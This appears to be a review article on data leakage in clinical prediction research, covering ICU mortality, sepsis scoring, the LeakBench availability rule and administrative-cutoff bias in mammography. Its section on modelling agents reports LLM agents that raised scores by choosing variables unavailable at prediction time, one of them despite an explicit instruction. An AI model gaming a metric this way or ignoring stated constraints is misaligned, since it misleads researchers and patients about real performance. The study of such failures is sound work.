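Suppose a patient enters intensive care on Monday and dies on Friday. By Tuesday the record holds the admission blood tests, ventilator settings and an antibiotic. On Thursday evening the doctors and family agree to stop treatment, and the doctors enter a comfort-care order. On Friday morning the laboratory reports a very high lactate, a sign that the organs are short of oxygen. After the death, the hospital's system calculates a four-day stay, and billing staff add codes for cardiac arrest and palliative care. A dataset built from completed stays contains all of these entries, but a model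 that predicts on Tuesday should have only those recorded by then.

### How late entries get into the input

Summary values that reveal the outcome are harder to spot than a late entry such as a comfort-care order. Researchers often describe a laboratory test by its last value, which is reasonable within a fixed window. Over a whole stay, however, the last value is the one closest to death for patients who die and closest to discharge for everyone else, when most have recovered. Length of stay, though an administrative field, is also unknown until the stay ends.

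In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita report a leak of this kind in an earlier version of their own model for predicting death in hospital. That version had received each patient's total length of stay in intensive care. The cohort contained only stays of at least 48 hours, and among these, longer stays more often ended in death. They removed the variable, dropped diagnosis codes because MIMIC-IV gives no time for them, and re-ran the models on data from the first 48 hours only. The corrected model had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.900 in different periods of MIMIC-IV, slightly below a standard tree model. They had also changed how the model represents each variable, so the leak is not the only difference between the old and new results.

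Diagnosis codes assigned at discharge are probably the most common leak. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, despite warnings in both datasets' documentation. The researchers also trained models to predict death from these codes alone. In their XGBoost model, the most important code was the one for a do-not-resuscitate order, and a code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th. They suggest that the cornea code indicates low risk because staff take the time to record such minor problems when a patient is stable.

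Some hospitals flag whether each diagnosis was present on admission. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* (2020) treats this flag as necessary, but also calls for removing do-not-resuscitate and palliative-care codes, because they apply to patients whom staff already expect to die. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders add the flag after the diagnosis. For example, a patient might arrive with unexplained abdominal pain that turns out to be appendicitis. The appendicitis was present on admission, but the diagnosis would not have been available to a model running that day. They recommend using the time when the hospital's system stored each entry.

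Free-text notes are harder to clean. According to *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), researchers usually filter notes by timestamp, drop discharge summaries and delete words that name the outcome, but indirect clues remain. A note at hour 20 that mentions a family meeting about goals of care would pass all three filters.

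### Mortality at 48 hours and over the full stay

A late entry in a patient's record can raise the scores and also change which method ranks first. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) compared three ways of predicting death from coded records. The study started from a transformer that summarises each point in a patient's timeline as 384 numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites those numbers as 3,072 features, with only 16 active at a time, so that researchers can try to work out what each feature stands for.

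They averaged the features over each patient's timeline and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They did the same with the original 384 numbers, and used token counts as a baseline. They ran all three on the full record and on a shorter window, which was 48 hours for the two hospital datasets. For INSPECT, a dataset of about 19,000 outpatients, the shorter window was one year of records with a three-year outcome. The table gives the AUROCs.

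| Data and window | Sparse features | Original numbers | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT, one year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The sparse features were best on all three datasets with the full record, but with the shorter window they were second on eICU and last on the other two. The eICU gap of 0.009 at 48 hours is well within the margin of error, and the INSPECT test had only 41 deaths, but the MIMIC-IV gap of 0.078 is large. The paper describes a 24-hour window for the hospital data but reports no scores for it.

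The sparse method keeps only the strongest signals at each point, so a decisive event such as withdrawal of treatment probably stands out more clearly than in the original numbers. On INSPECT, allowing 128 active features instead of 16 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.960. Sainsbury and colleagues take this as evidence that sparse features suit event prediction. But they ran that test only on full records, so the additional features may just be better at detecting the end of the record.

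One token marks death. Sainsbury and colleagues left it out of the token counts, but they do not describe doing the same for the other two methods. If it stayed in, it could explain AUROCs close to 1. Because the token counts exclude it, it can't explain why their score on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.945 to 0.864. Part of that fall comes from losing late entries that reveal the outcome, and part from losing legitimate information, since a patient's condition on day five predicts survival better than their condition on day two.

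A 48-hour window prevents the leak only for patients who are still in hospital at hour 48. For someone who dies at hour 30, the window contains the whole stay, including the final entries. Sainsbury and colleagues cut the events at 48 hours but do not mention excluding these patients. Uddin and colleagues did exclude them. By their counts, 1,994 of the roughly 7,100 hospital deaths among patients with a first ICU stay in MIMIC-IV happened in the ICU before hour 48.

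Researchers who re-run a comparison at 24 and 48 hours should use the same patients both times, those still in hospital at hour 48. Otherwise the scores change with the patients as well as with the window. If one method leads only when the window extends to discharge, its lead probably depends on late entries.

### Sepsis scores after treatment has begun

When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, the orders enter the record at once. Like other signs of how intensively staff are treating a patient, these orders can raise a risk score without giving the doctor new information.

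*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured this effect in the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software that many US hospitals use. The model gives every inpatient a new score every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. It took each stay's highest score as its prediction, then limited which scores counted. The table shows recall and precision at the hospital's own alert threshold.

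| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so a test that uses only scores from before that point still includes many patients whose doctors had already acted. Using only scores from before the first blood culture alone gave an AUROC of 0.53, while using only those from before the first order for fluids gave 0.61. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the model's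 inputs probably encode the clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

Earlier predictions are also harder because there is less data. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and drug orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Roughly 0.06 of the Epic model's drop may therefore come from its reliance on what clinicians do, and the rest from the difficulty of predicting earlier.

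The way the study scores a stay may also lower the AUROC. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so longer stays tend to get higher scores, which may help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The way researchers combine scores can change the AUROC a great deal. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that a newer version of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

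*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024) reports a median lead time of zero minutes between the older version's alert and the onset of sepsis.

Hospitals train the newer version of the sepsis model on their own records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Boston area without showing staff the scores. They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check, which keeps only the scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, the AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall with this restriction.

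Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so their main analysis had already left out most of the scores that came after those orders. When they kept only the scores from before the lactate order, which plays no part in that date, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this restriction also changed the mix of patients, probably by raising the share with sepsis.

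*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), a larger study, is more favourable to the new version. It covers 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, report that this range fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the test stopped at the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The new version therefore seems to detect sepsis in some patients before staff act, which the old one did not do in Michigan.

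The alert may still come too late to help much. In Boston, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, it came a median of 3.4 hours before the onset of Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. This comparison is rough because the two studies may date the onset differently.

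Kamran and colleagues call the use of treatment orders label leakage. Yang and colleagues disagree, because the orders are in the record when the model runs. They consider the score valid for ranking patients whom doctors are already investigating, but not for claiming that the model warns doctors early. To test that claim, they suggest choosing a visible sign of recognition in advance, such as the first relevant test order, and repeating the evaluation with other plausible signs. They also warn against reading the drop in AUROC as the exact contribution of the doctors' judgement, since cutting at that sign changes which patients and predictions remain.

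### An availability rule for each variable

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, turned the question of timing into a rule that software can apply. Every variable $j$ gets a label that depends on the time $t_j$ at which it becomes available and the prediction time $t_{\text{pred}}$:

$$A_j = \mathbf{1}(t_j \le t_{\text{pred}})$$

The label is 1 if the variable is available in time and 0 if not. A variable calculated from others takes the lowest label among its sources. A "risk score" built from age and length of stay gets 0 because length of stay is labeled 0. If a model's developer doesn't state the sources of a calculated variable, LeakBench treats that variable as unavailable.

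When a model uses any variables labelled 0, the software refits the model without them. The patients, model type and settings stay the same, so the difference between the two scores measures what the late variables added.

Bao and colleagues applied the rule to predicting death in hospital on three datasets. The first was synthetic, with about 8% mortality, and predictions were made at admission. The late variables were procedures, length of stay and complications that arose after admission. A model they built carelessly on purpose had an AUPRC of 0.45 with these variables and 0.27 without them. They had set the strength of the variables to match an earlier study of real patients, so the result shows that the check works but is not independent evidence of how large such leaks usually are.

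On 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions with 2.0% mortality, the model made its predictions 24 hours after admission. Laboratory values from six hours before admission to 24 hours after it were treated as available at that point, while length of stay, procedures and laboratory values from the whole stay were not. Including the later variables raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07.

The difference between the two gains comes mostly from the low death rate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model ranks 490 survivors, or 5% of them, above all 200. The AUROC is 0.95, but the AUPRC is only about 0.16 because most of the patients at the top of the list survive. If a late variable lets the model move all but 49 of those survivors below the patients who die, the AUROC rises only to 0.995, while the AUPRC rises to about 0.60. A serious leak can therefore look like a modest improvement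 in a table that lists only AUROCs.

The third dataset came from Chinese hospitals, whose discharge summaries flag diagnoses as present on admission. Bao and colleagues excluded two of the 14 hospitals because their recorded death rates were implausibly low, leaving 1,793,961 admissions with 0.52% mortality. After the refit, the careless model had an AUPRC of 0.126, close to the 0.120 of a model the researchers built by hand from admission data. They show the careless model's score before the refit only in a chart, but they give numbers for a similar case, in which a small language model that wrote its own modelling code reached 0.28 with late variables and 0.14 without them.

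In these data, the AUROC was 0.925 for all hospitals combined and 0.866 at the worst one. The researchers also tested the model on each hospital after training it on the others. About a quarter of the patients had codes that were absent from the training data, but the AUROC among them was 0.84 to 0.96, so unfamiliar codes did not by themselves make the model fail.

Late variables also exaggerate how useful a model would be. Bao and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the deaths a model flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If staff act on any risk of 5% or more, 19 false alarms cancel one correct alert. On MIMIC-IV, the net benefit per 10,000 patients was 138 correct alerts with the late variables and 85 after the refit.

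### Modelling agents that choose their own variables

Researchers increasingly let software agents explore data, pick variables, fit prediction models and try to raise the models' scores. LeakBench tests whether these agents choose variables that would not yet exist at prediction time.

This can happen without a language model. Bao and colleagues ran a simple procedure that repeatedly adds whichever variable raises the validation score most. On the synthetic data, it chose every late variable in all ten runs, whether it was maximizing AUROC or AUPRC, because late variables improve both.

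The next experiment tested agents based on commercial language models, also on the synthetic data. In one version, the agent had to maximise AUROC and the instructions did not mention a prediction time. In the other, the instructions were to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent chose a late variable.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
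|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The agents that leaked when their instructions gave no prediction time did not break any rule. They were told to get a high score, and the instructions left out a condition that a human statistician would probably have assumed. DeepSeek V3's nine leaks under the explicit instruction are more worrying because the agent ignored the condition. The two newer models followed it every time.

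Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model in the table that avoided the late variables without being told to. It confirmed that they raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they wouldn't be available at admission. It had only three runs, though, so the data are compatible with a true leak rate as high as 71%. Bao and colleagues also ran it through a chat application instead of the set-up they used for the other models. An earlier Claude model leaked in all four of its runs, but on a different version of the task, so the two results don't show that Claude improved.

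The comparison between August and September is also imperfect because the researchers no longer have full transcripts of the August runs, and the models, their interfaces and the test software all changed in between. In a first September batch with DeepSeek, 9 of the 20 runs ended without a readable answer, and the researchers then raised the agent's step limit from five to eight. The ten-run results are from the second batch, and even zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%.

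In August, Bao and colleagues also tried stronger measures. Adding a warning that a checker would look for leaks reduced DeepSeek V3's leaking runs to 5 of 10 and GPT-4o's to zero. When the agent received the checker's findings and could revise its choice, neither model leaked in ten runs. In a smaller test with an open model, telling the agent that inputs must exist at the prediction time, without naming the offending variables, fixed all three runs, while telling it only that it had failed fixed none.

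### Why a variable's source matters more than its name

A simpler safeguard is a list of forbidden column names, such as "length of stay" or "procedures". Bao and colleagues tested it by changing only the column names in the synthetic data. One version used meaningless codes, and another gave the late variables names that suggested admission data, such as "severity index" for length of stay.

The procedure that adds the most useful variable still chose all three late variables in every run, because it uses the values in a column, not its name. The name filter caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names and in none with the new ones. It also missed a late variable combined with others into a "composite risk" score. The availability rule caught the leak every time, because renaming a column or combining it with others doesn't change when its contents became available.

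Variable names can still help an agent that understands them. In a small test with an open language model, two of five runs with the original names avoided the late variables, compared with none of the five readable runs with changed names.

The source check relies on what a developer declares, so a variable that really comes from length of stay passes if the developer says it comes from age and sex. LeakBench can instead read the sources from the agent's code, which makes a false declaration harder. This approach still misses leaks introduced during data preparation, such as scaling a value using the average of all patients, including those in the test set.

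LeakBench also checks calibration, reporting by hospital, the handling of unfamiliar codes and net benefit. Bao and colleagues chose the thresholds for these checks themselves and did not test how sensitive most of the results are to them. The leakage check has no threshold, but it depends on the availability labels, which they also assigned. No independent clinicians or statisticians have yet confirmed the labels or the rules, so the researchers call LeakBench a test bed, not a validated benchmark. The labels for the Chinese data could also be wrong because they rely on the present-on-admission flag, which Ramadan and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to what the hospital knew at the time.

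## Follow-up that ends on a fixed calendar date

An input can satisfy LeakBench's availability rule and still reveal the label. Suppose a study of five-year cancer risk used a mammogram from March 2024 and stopped collecting outcomes in January 2026. The mammogram shows nothing that happened after it was taken, so it satisfies the rule. By January 2026, the researchers could have learned that the woman had developed cancer, but not that she had stayed free of it for five years. A 2024 mammogram can therefore appear in the test only with the label "cancer", and a model can label it correctly by detecting that the image is recent, whatever the woman's risk.

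Xu and colleagues, working with mammograms, described this mechanism in July 2026 and named it administrative-cutoff leakage. It can occur only if the input reveals roughly when the hospital recorded it and recent records have less follow-up than old ones.

### How the cutoff removes healthy patients

Censoring means that follow-up stops before the outcome has happened, so researchers know only that the patient was free of it up to that point. It happens when a patient moves away or changes hospital, and it happens to everyone still under observation at the administrative cutoff. For a record dated $D$ and a cutoff $\tau$, the longest possible follow-up is

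$$A = \tau - D$$

If the patient would have left the hospital's care after a time $G$, follow-up lasts at most the smaller of $G$ and $A$.

Most studies label a record for an $n$-year horizon by the rule in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*. A mammogram is positive if a cancer diagnosis followed within $n$ years, and negative if the woman had at least $n$ years of follow-up without one. All other mammograms drop out of the test. A positive label can come from a record with one month of follow-up, but a negative label always needs $n$ years. The share of records too close to the cutoff to supply a negative label is

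$$\rho(n) = \frac{\#\{i : D_i > \tau - n\}}{\#\{i : D_i \le \tau\}}$$

Suppose that a different group of 1,000 women has a mammogram on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025, and that follow-up ends on 1 January 2026. In every group, 20 women develop cancer in each year after the mammogram, so risk does not depend on the mammogram date.

| Year of mammogram | Years of follow-up | Cancers seen within five years | Confirmed free of cancer at five years |
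|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021, each year | 5 to 8 | 100 | 900 |
| 2022 | 4 | 80 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Half of the records are too close to the cutoff, so $\rho(5)$ is 0.5. The test set has 600 women with cancer and 3,600 without. If a model ranks the women by date alone and scores later mammograms as riskier, the 200 cancers from 2022 onwards outrank every control. The other 400 cancers have the same spread of dates as the controls, so on average they outrank half of the controls. The AUROC is (200 × 1 + 400 × 0.5) / 600 = 0.67.

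More generally, if a share $q$ of the cases comes from records too recent to supply controls, and risk does not change over time, ranking records by date gives an AUROC of $(1+q)/2$. This share grows with the horizon. With a two-year horizon, only the 20 cancers from 2025 lack controls from the same date, and the AUROC is 0.53.

### Why the C-index can escape the problem

Studies that predict when an event will happen often report Harrell's C-index instead of, or alongside, the AUROC. It compares pairs of patients in which one has an observed event before the other's follow-up ends. The index is the share of these pairs in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher risk score:

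$$C = \Pr(s_i > s_j \mid \delta_i = 1,\; Y_i < Y_j)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $Y$ is the time to the event or to censoring, and $\delta$ is 1 if the researchers observed the event. A C-index of 0.5 is chance level. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a review in which more than 80% of survival studies used a C-index as their main measure. They argue that researchers rely on it far too much, partly because the pairs it can compare may not represent all pairs.

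In the invented example, however, the date shortcut does not raise the index. A woman who develops cancer two years after her mammogram must have had the mammogram at least two years before the cutoff. The same is true of every woman compared with her, because they were all still under observation at two years. Both groups have the same spread of dates, so ranking by date gives 0.5.

This balance depends on healthy patients staying under observation until the cutoff. A diagnosis is recorded whenever it happens, but a woman is recorded as healthy only when she comes back. If she had a mammogram in 2024 and her next one is due in 2026, she may have no documented follow-up. Women with older mammograms have had time to return. Controls therefore tend to have older records than cases, and the date alone gives a C-index above 0.5.

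Almost any signal that separates cases from controls can also raise a model's C-index. In a Swedish mammography test set, Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026, *Beyond AUC*) found that at most 1.3% of comparable pairs consisted of two women with cancer. One recent model had a C-index of 0.75 on that set but ordered the cancers by time of diagnosis no better than chance.

### Testing for a date shortcut

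The most direct test of the first condition is to train a separate model to predict a record's date from the input, without showing it any outcomes. Medical images often contain information about the scanner or site that produced them. *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* (2023) describes a network that identified the scanner's make and model from the image with over 97% accuracy. According to *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), the site of a brain scan was easier to predict than any clinical characteristic, even from a network with random weights. Neither study predicted dates, but hospitals replace scanners and change settings over the years, so these features can help predict when an image was taken.

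Sometimes the length of follow-up is itself a model input, which leaks the same information more directly. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns against this.

To measure how much a test rewards the shortcut, Xu and colleagues use the date as the risk score, with later dates counted as riskier. This date-only benchmark requires no model:

$$\text{AUROC}_n(D) = \Pr(D_i > D_j \mid i \text{ had the event within } n \text{ years},\; j \text{ was event-free beyond } n \text{ years})$$

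The same substitution gives a date-only C-index. A high value shows that a model could score well on the test using the date alone, but not that a particular model has used the date.

For that, the researchers propose outcome-conditional date concordance (OCDC). It takes pairs of records with the same event status and follow-up times within a tolerance $w$, and asks how often the later record gets the higher predicted risk. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of such pairs with $D_i > D_j$, and $\hat r_n$ is the predicted $n$-year risk, then

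$$\text{OCDC}_n = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\hat r_n(i)>\hat r_n(j))+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(\hat r_n(i)=\hat r_n(j))\Big]$$

Two women might both have stayed free of cancer for four years, one after a mammogram in 2014 and the other after one in 2016. A model that does not use the date should give the 2016 mammogram the higher risk score about half the time.

A value near 0.5 is only partly reassuring. When follow-up ends mainly because of the cutoff, two healthy patients with equal follow-up must have records from nearly the same date. A model that can tell 2014 from 2019, but not 2018 from 2019, could rely heavily on the shortcut and still score near 0.5 on these pairs.

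### A simulation in which nobody's risk differs

Xu and colleagues first tested the mechanism on 10,000 simulated patient records dated from 2018 to 2025, with a cutoff in 2026. Each record had 32 features that depended on the date and 96 that were noise. Every patient had the same event rate of 0.07 a year, so no feature could help predict who would have the event.

As they strengthened the link between the features and the date, a separate model's AUROC for predicting the date rose from 0.50 to 0.997. They then trained three kinds of risk model on the features: a classifier with a yes-or-no output for each horizon, a survival model that divides time into intervals, and a Cox model, the standard regression for survival data.

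The simulation had three versions. In the first, follow-up was even, running to the cutoff unless the patient left earlier. In the second, recent patients without an event had shorter documented follow-up than earlier ones. In the third, a positive control, risk actually rose over the years. The table gives the five-year AUROCs and the range of C-indices across the three models.

| Version | Date alone | Classifier | Interval survival model | Cox model | C-index |
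|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even follow-up | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 0.453 | 0.505–0.506 |
| Uneven follow-up | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.606–0.610 |
| Rising risk | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.587–0.597 |

With even follow-up, the date alone explains the 0.74. Under the simulation's settings, about 47% of the events seen within five years come from records too recent to supply controls, and (1 + 0.47) / 2 is about 0.74. The classifier therefore gained as much as any model could from the date. Models scored near chance when the features carried no date information.

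The Cox model did not learn the shortcut in this version because it trains by comparing each patient who has an event with everyone still under observation at the same time after their own record date. Recent and old records have the same risk in that comparison. When follow-up was uneven, the comparison groups contained too few recent patients, and the Cox model learned the date as readily as the other models.

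The interval survival model's AUROC of 0.733 is more surprising, because this model also accounts for censoring. Its OCDC was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the classifier, so its scores followed the date less closely. These patients did not differ in risk, so even a slight tendency to rate recent records higher could have brought the AUROC close to 0.74. In real data, where some patients are at higher risk, such a slight tendency would matter much less.

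### Reweighting, longer follow-up and a smaller cohort

The standard correction for censoring gives extra weight to patients whose outcome is known. If only one in four similar patients stayed under observation for five years, that patient counts four times. This can't work for records from 2024, because there is nobody to give the weight to when no patient from that year could have five years of follow-up.

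Xu and colleagues compared reweighting with two changes to the data. One extended follow-up until every record had at least five years. The other restricted the cohort to records dated at least five years before the cutoff, which discarded 57% of all records. The table gives the interval survival model's five-year AUROC.

| Remedy | Even follow-up | Uneven follow-up | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
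| None | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| Reweighting | 0.704 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Longer follow-up | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.581 |
| Restricted cohort | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.532 |

When follow-up was even, lengthening it and restricting the cohort each returned the AUROC to chance, the correct result for patients with identical risk. Only lengthening it did so when follow-up was uneven. Every patient in the restricted cohort could have had five years of follow-up, but healthy patients with later records still had fewer documented visits and were less likely to qualify as controls. Reweighting raised the C-index from 0.606 to 0.621, although the correct value was 0.5.

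The researchers draw a simple rule from these results. A study that predicts $n$ years ahead needs at least $n$ years between its latest input and the cutoff:

$$\tau - \max_i D_i \ge n$$

A five-year study with a cutoff of 1 January 2026 should use no record later than 1 January 2021. Researchers who cannot wait or discard records can shorten the horizon. The AUROC of 0.630 shows that following the rule is not always enough, so researchers should also compare documented follow-up in event-free patients from earlier and more recent years. A registry that records diagnoses wherever they are made helps because it does not depend on patients returning to one hospital.

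Xu and colleagues describe, but did not test, another approach: removing date information from the inputs, for instance by making images from different scanners look alike. They point out that some date information could remain and that the process might remove real signs of disease.

### When disease rates really change

The date can legitimately help a model predict risk, because screening improves, treatments change and some diseases become rarer. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a cardiovascular model for UK primary care predicted slightly too much risk for later dates, in line with a known fall in the disease there.

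The positive control tests whether the remedies preserve this kind of signal. In this simulation, the event rate rose with the record date, from 0.033 a year for the oldest records to 0.148 for the newest. With longer follow-up, the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.581 and the C-index from 0.587 to 0.565. Both remained above chance, as they should. The fall in AUROC also means that most of the original score above chance came from the cutoff, even though the simulated trend was real and steep.

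Restricting the cohort removed more of the real signal, leaving an AUROC of 0.532 (standard deviation 0.028 across runs), which is hard to tell from chance. The remaining records covered only the first three of seven years, when the event rate less than doubled. Finding no effect of date in a restricted cohort therefore doesn't show that disease rates were stable over the whole period.

OCDC does not distinguish the two explanations either. When risk really rose, it was between 0.74 and 0.88, which is within the range that the cutoff alone produced. The better test is to run the date-only benchmark after every patient has full follow-up. If the date still predicts the outcome, the disease or the way doctors detect it has probably changed.

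### The same mammograms with five more years of outcomes

Xu and colleagues then ran this test on 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. In the original dataset, outcomes also stopped in August 2020, and the median documented follow-up was 4.5 years for earlier exams and 1.3 years for later ones. The researchers extended the outcomes to August 2025, which raised the median to 5.9 years, and left the images and their dates unchanged.

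They trained one network on each version, with the same design, settings and split of women into training and test sets. Neither received the exam date. A third network, trained to predict the year of the exam from the image, reached an AUROC of 0.83, so the images contain information about when they were taken. The table gives the AUROCs for predicting cancer.

| Horizon | Date alone, outcomes to 2020 | Date alone, outcomes to 2025 | Model, outcomes to 2020 | Model, outcomes to 2025 |
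|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The model seemed to predict cancer better at longer horizons when outcomes were recorded only to 2020. That is implausible for a real risk model and matches the growing share of exams with too little follow-up, which rose from 39% at two years to 86% at five. The improvement disappeared when outcomes were extended to 2025. The C-index fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, so it alone would have given little sign of the problem.

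The drop from 0.86 to 0.68 combines two effects, because the extended outcomes changed both the training labels and the test labels. Testing the first model on the extended labels would have shown whether it was worse than the second at finding women at risk or had only looked better than it was. Xu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The cases also differ between the two versions. When outcomes stopped in 2020, a cancer after a 2019 exam counted only if it was diagnosed within about a year, so the tumour may already have been visible on the exam. The extended data add cancers that appeared later and could be harder to predict. This probably explains little of the drop, since the second model scored the same at two years as at five.

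The model's OCDC was 0.56 to 0.58 with outcomes up to 2020 and 0.49 with outcomes up to 2025. The values for outcomes up to 2020 are well below those of the simulated classifier, and ranking the exams by date alone would have beaten the model at every horizon. The model seems to have used some date information along with real signs of risk.

After the extension, the date-only C-index was 0.50 and the AUROC at most 0.55, which suggests that cancer rates in this cohort changed little between 2013 and 2020. The paper calls the test exams "de-drifted" without giving the procedure. If the researchers had removed a trend from the test set, the date-only scores would be weaker evidence about whether one existed.

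### Earlier work on the same bias

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reply to Xu and colleagues and no independent repeat of their mammography experiment. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) had already come across the underlying statistical problem while predicting when customers would cancel a music subscription, and described it in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*.

In a study of subscription cancellations, observation of all customers ended on 29 January 2017, so recent subscribers had short follow-up. One network accounted for censoring. The other learned from yes-or-no labels and ignored customers whose outcome was unknown, so its training data contained too many cancellations. This second network had the better Brier score at long horizons, even with the usual reweighting, although it should have done worse.

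A simulation showed why, using people with identical risk and one input that revealed when each person's follow-up would end. The network trained on yes-or-no labels learned the correct probability of remaining event-free up to that time, but predicted a probability of almost zero for later times. Those later predictions are absurd as forecasts, but they match the labels, because the label for a later time is known only if the person had the event before follow-up ended. The network's predictions got a better reweighted Brier score than the true probabilities did.

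Kvamme and Borgan proposed applying the restricted cohort to the test set, scoring predictions for time $t$ only on people whose possible follow-up lasts at least that long, whether or not they had the event. In their simulation, the true probabilities scored best under this method. They also found that the bias faded when the inputs were related to the cutoff only in a complicated way, and they expected it to matter mainly for flexible models such as neural networks.

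*Survival Analysis with Limited Overlap and Censoring Distribution Shift* deals with a related problem. Preventive surgery, for example, ends the period in which doctors could observe a cancer develop, and which patients receive it can change over time. Extending the study's cutoff would not solve this, because the surgery has prevented the outcome.

### Long horizons in hospital data

The risk is greatest when the prediction horizon is long compared with the years the database covers. Zheng and Tseng (*Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting*, 2026) used MIMIC-IV, which covers about 14 years, to predict four chronic diseases over ten years. They dropped patients who had no event and less than ten years of follow-up. In the final test set, 17,066 of 27,122 labels (63%) were positive.

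Follow-up in Zheng and Tseng's study ended at the patient's last hospital discharge. A control therefore had to be admitted by about 2012 and still be using the same hospital ten years later, while a case could come from almost any year. The admission date can also be partly inferred from the input, because US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015 and Zheng and Tseng grouped the two sets of codes into separate categories. An admission with ICD-10 categories can't have ten years of follow-up, so every such admission with a known outcome has a positive label.

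Zheng and Tseng's baseline model had an AUROC of 0.879, and adding common disease sequences raised it to 0.884. Both models had access to the code categories, so the clue does not obviously explain the gap, but it may have raised both scores. Zheng and Tseng do not report a date-only benchmark. In a separate test on patients from later years, they shortened the horizon to three years because ten-year controls were so scarce, and the added sequences no longer improved the AUROC or AUPRC. That test also used different training years, so the shorter horizon may not be the reason.

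A quick check would be to score each admission only by whether its codes belong to the newer edition. If this score had an AUROC well above 0.5, the ten-year analysis would need a shorter horizon or an earlier cohort.

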